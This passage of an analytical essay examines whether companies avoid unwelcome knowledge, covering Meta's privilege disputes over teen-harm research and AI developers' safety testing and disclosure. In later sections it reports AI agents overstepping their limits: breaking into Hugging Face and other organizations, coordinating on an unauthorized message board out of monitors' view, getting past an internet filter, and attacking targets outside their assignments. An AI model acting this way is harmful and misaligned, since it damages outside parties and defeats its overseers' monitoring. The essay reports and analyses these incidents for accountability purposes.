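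Other judges have looked at the same documents and disagreed:

| Court | Date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Superior Court of the District of Columbia | October 2025, confirmed January 2026 | The exception applies |
| Federal court in Northern California | January 2026 | It does not apply, because earlier versions of the research survive |
| State court in Los Angeles | January 2026 | It does not apply without destruction or concealment of evidence |
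| District of Columbia Court of Appeals | July 2026 | Refuses to overturn the first ruling |

In the first ruling, the judge wrote that the question of whether Meta had in fact committed a crime, fraud or misconduct was not before her. She needed only probable cause, a lower standard than the "more likely than not" that English courts usually require. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she also declined to reconsider, saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages. The appeal did not settle the matter either. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding of fraud.

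The federal magistrate judge, Peter Kang, asked whether lawyers had advised anyone to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence, according to the summary of his reasoning in Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026). Researchers had discussed changing a passage in the proposal for a study called MYST but left it unchanged. They did edit the slides. Meta still had the earlier versions of everything, so Kang ordered it to hand those over and left the legal advice confidential. In May he again refused to apply the exception to messages about a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

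Comparing versions of a document can show what a lawyer persuaded a team to delete, but it does little about research that never took place. If the lawyer persuaded the team to drop a question before anyone collected data, both versions may survive without containing an answer. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta as saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". That responds to a charge of concealment, but it could also be true of a company that had avoided producing the findings.

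The Los Angeles ruling held that legal advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it remains privileged if nobody destroys or conceals evidence. Meta's opponents may tell a jury that the company changed or dropped a study, but they may not use privileged advice to show why. That advice is some of the best evidence of whether the company chose to remain ignorant.

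Business groups think the first ruling went too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers routinely warn employees against careless language, such as presenting one person's guess as the company's conclusion. If any advice that makes a claim harder to prove counted as misconduct, companies could not safely ask for advice. The objection to the judge's broad wording is reasonable, especially for the edits to slides. It is less convincing for a study that lawyers wanted to block, because rewording would have fixed any careless language.

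Of the items about Meta, the research that lawyers reportedly tried to block comes closest to meeting the working test. The researchers had grounds for suspicion, a study was available, and the lawsuits meant that the findings could have consequences. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine, so there is good evidence that researchers believed their lawyers were limiting research because of legal risk. But the messages are second-hand accounts of the advice. Establishing strategic ignorance would require evidence that someone suspected what the research would show and followed the advice because they did not want it confirmed.

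### Documents that Meta withheld

The plaintiffs in the roughly 4,300 federal lawsuits have since challenged Meta's privilege claims. In September 2026 the judge told Meta to reconsider 300 claims, after the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). They pointed to a company hat embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. In October Meta agreed to a much larger review under an independent special master, but the judge would not let it use an AI tool to recheck 170,000 documents (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*).

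On 13 November the plaintiffs asked the court to punish Meta. Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026) reports their claim that Meta itself had concluded that it wrongly withheld or redacted about 93% of the documents rechecked so far. Meta called the request a litigation tactic and said that it had acted in good faith. In March it had argued that the files it released late were a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it had produced. Both claims can be true because the 93% is a share of the documents rechecked, while Meta's fraction is a share of everything produced. If Meta had released 50,000 documents late, for example, they would be about 2% of the total.

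Wrongly withholding a finished document is either deliberate concealment or an error, such as an overworked reviewer applying the wrong standard thousands of times. Neither is strategic ignorance, but claims of legal privilege can hide evidence that an organization avoided learning something, as in the Post Office's defence of Horizon. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reports that newly unredacted documents show Meta rejected internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

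The states' own lawsuit ended without a verdict. In August 2026, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years, according to WLRN's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that the company settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, and that its 2025 revenue was $201 billion. The yearly payment is a little under 1% of that revenue.

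The states had mainly accused Meta of hiding what it knew. *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* (Kerr, 2026) reports that they opened the trial by alleging that the company had covered up research showing Instagram was addictive. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies found far more harmful experiences among young users than Meta publicly admitted. Meta would not have had those studies if it had consistently avoided research. It may have concluded from their exposure that having such research was risky, which would fit the researchers' claim that lawyers became more involved after 2021, but that sequence does not prove the motive.

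### Missing and late safety reports in 2025

The best-documented complaints about frontier models concern the publication of safety information. Developers usually publish a system card or model card, a report on the tests they ran and the risks they found. In 2025, developers released three prominent models without one.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that the company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. This explanation is somewhat reasonable, because OpenAI was about to release more capable models with a full report. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models, and a weaker model can still have new faults. OpenAI published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 in May.

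Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Critics said the card lacked detail. Calling the release experimental made little difference to the people already using the model, though it may have reflected a real plan to gather feedback before a full launch.

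xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in late August, about six weeks afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the delay publicly, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before its release.

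Developers published some reports late and others not at all, but this is weak evidence of strategic ignorance. Google said it had tested its model, and Hendrycks said the same of xAI's. If so, the companies had results that the public did not, and the complaint is about disclosure. Outsiders could not check those assurances until the reports appeared, and they cannot tell from a short report whether a company left out difficult results or never looked for them. OpenAI's decision not to write a report for GPT-4.1 might mean that it never ran some tests, but that is speculation.

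### Claims of shortened testing

Complaints about rushed testing bear more directly on what developers chose to learn. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

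The following April, the Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that some testers had less than a week to examine a forthcoming model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible for tests with fixed questions, but automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

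Independent testers gave some support to the complaint. METR, a non-profit organization that measures what AI models can do, said in its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that it had tested the models in a relatively short time and had tried only simple ways of getting them to act on their own. It expected that more effort could draw out better performance, so its results are closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what the models could do.

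The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done little testing of specially trained versions of its models. An evaluator can train a version on biological research, for example, to find out what a determined user might get from it. The ordinary version may look safer because it lacks this training or because it refuses to answer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that leaving out such tests could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI replied that experts had not agreed on how to do this testing, and that it was confident in its methods and described them openly.

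The limited use of specially trained copies and the short testing periods given to some outsiders resemble the weak test in the worked example. There is reasonably good evidence of both practices. They are consistent with avoidance, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone chose them because a stronger test might have given a bad result.

### When developers learned of their agents' break-ins

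In 2026, AI agents began to break into computer systems outside their developers' control, so a developer may know less about an attack than its victims do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and reporting by Fortune.

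OpenAI did not recognize its own attack for a week, which shows a serious gap in its monitoring. METR found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. Better monitoring would presumably have picked up some of that traffic. But nothing here shows that anyone at OpenAI suspected the agents and decided not to look, so the episode does not meet the third part of the test.

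METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI and Redwood Research, another safety organization, published their findings. Its stated subject is what the agents did and why. Finding out what employees had suspected beforehand, and whether anyone had turned down better monitoring, would require staff messages and interviews. A review of the agents does not clear the people who ran them, any more than a review of Horizon's design cleared the Post Office's prosecutors.

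Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during wrongly configured evaluations. The earliest breach dated to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems. For up to four months before the announcement, staff may have not noticed the breaches, been investigating them, or known about them and said nothing. Only the last would be concealment. Not noticing would be strategic ignorance only if someone had put off looking. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

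OpenAI's later disclosures came after similarly varied delays. By 25 September it had revealed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It took no more than five days to report a second incident, which happened on 20 September, when an agent got around an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI may have reported this incident sooner because it had become more open, because its monitoring had improved or because the incident was easier to understand.

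*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations limited what Anthropic could learn about its models' dangerous hacking skills, but the tests had harmed outsiders, so it had good reason to stop them until it fixed the problem. OpenAI's September pause also covered both evaluation and training. Such halts should be judged by whether the developer releases its models or expands their use before testing resumes, because it would then be doing so without the information the missing tests would have provided.

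### Bad results that developers have published or acted on

Developers have also looked for unwelcome results and published them. In its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google stated that the model had reached an internal warning level for cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, so the report did not trigger the most demanding duties. But the statement gave critics material to dispute that judgement, and a company concerned only with deniability would have been unwise to include it.

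OpenAI let the UK government's AI Security Institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters against hacking turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI allowed a demanding test by an outsider with no product to sell, under conditions that made a bad result more likely, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of avoiding such findings.

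The strongest contrary case is that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which relied on The Wall Street Journal. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI completed a test, received a bad result and bore a large cost. Its earlier incidents may have made testing worthwhile, because another break-in after several months of bad publicity would have been unusually damaging, which raises the liability for an unknown defect.

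Meta also provides a counterexample. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta's own checks as sufficient. Even so, the delay means that somebody looked for problems before the launch.

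These examples show that developers do not avoid all unwelcome knowledge, but not how many tests the same companies have declined. If a developer considers ten awkward questions, investigates seven and publishes every answer, its reports will look frank even though they omit the other three. Someone would need the list of proposed tests to find those three, just as an investigator of draft legal advice needs the files that nobody complained about.

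An evaluator working inside the company might see that list. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organizations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Later that month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord, not enforceable in court, that covers internal controls and an outside auditor.

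Those promises concern future access, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone avoided knowledge earlier in the year. Their value will depend on whether the evaluators can see the tests that staff proposed and managers rejected, and can speak publicly without the developer's permission. Meta's settlement with the states, which covers social media, is more specific on this point. It requires an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and a right to communicate with the states' attorneys general.

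### Cost, speed, secrecy and immature tests

Developers may limit testing for reasons unrelated to fear of the results, most obviously a lack of time. A company racing its competitors may skip a two-month test because it would delay a release, and would skip it even if it were certain to pass.

The worked example suggests how to tell the difference. As before, there is a 30% chance of a defect, and not testing costs the developer 9 on average. Suppose one developer is short of time, so a test costs it 10, but a repair costs 20. Another can test for 1 but would pay 40 for a repair.

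| Average cost to the developer | No test | Ordinary test | Free test with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of time | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Afraid of the result | 9 | 13 | 12 |

A developer in a hurry and a developer afraid of the results both refuse an ordinary test, so the refusal alone doesn't show why they refused. If the test is free and causes no delay, the hurried developer accepts it, but the fearful one still refuses.

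Outside evaluators who fund their own work come fairly close to providing such a test, although the developer still has to give them secure access and staff time. OpenAI's agreement to the British tests of Astra is therefore evidence against fear as an explanation in that case. Turning down a competent evaluator who needed little from the company would be much better evidence of avoidance than a rushed schedule. A developer could also accept the offer but allow only a few days, and so appear cooperative while learning little. The complaints about testing in 2025 matter mainly because of this possibility.

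A developer may publish little about an evaluation in order to keep dangerous methods secret. A detailed description of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack, for example, might help the next person try it. This is a reason to withhold results from the public, but it does not explain a decision not to run the test or not to show the results to a government institute. It also does little to explain why a report on a matter such as deception is missing, since a summary would give an attacker little help.

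Immature tests can be a reasonable excuse for not acting on a finding. METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A developer might reasonably hesitate to rely on a test that its own designers distrust, whether to delay a product or to call a model safe.

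A company's objection to its own methods is suspicious when it comes only after a bad result. Meta said that expectation effects had spoiled Project Mercury, and they may have. One way to check would be to look at its other pilot studies that asked people how they felt, including any with reassuring results. If Meta also stopped the studies that had the same flaw, its explanation would be much stronger. If it continued them or quoted their findings in public, the decision to end Mercury would look more like a reaction to the result than to the method.
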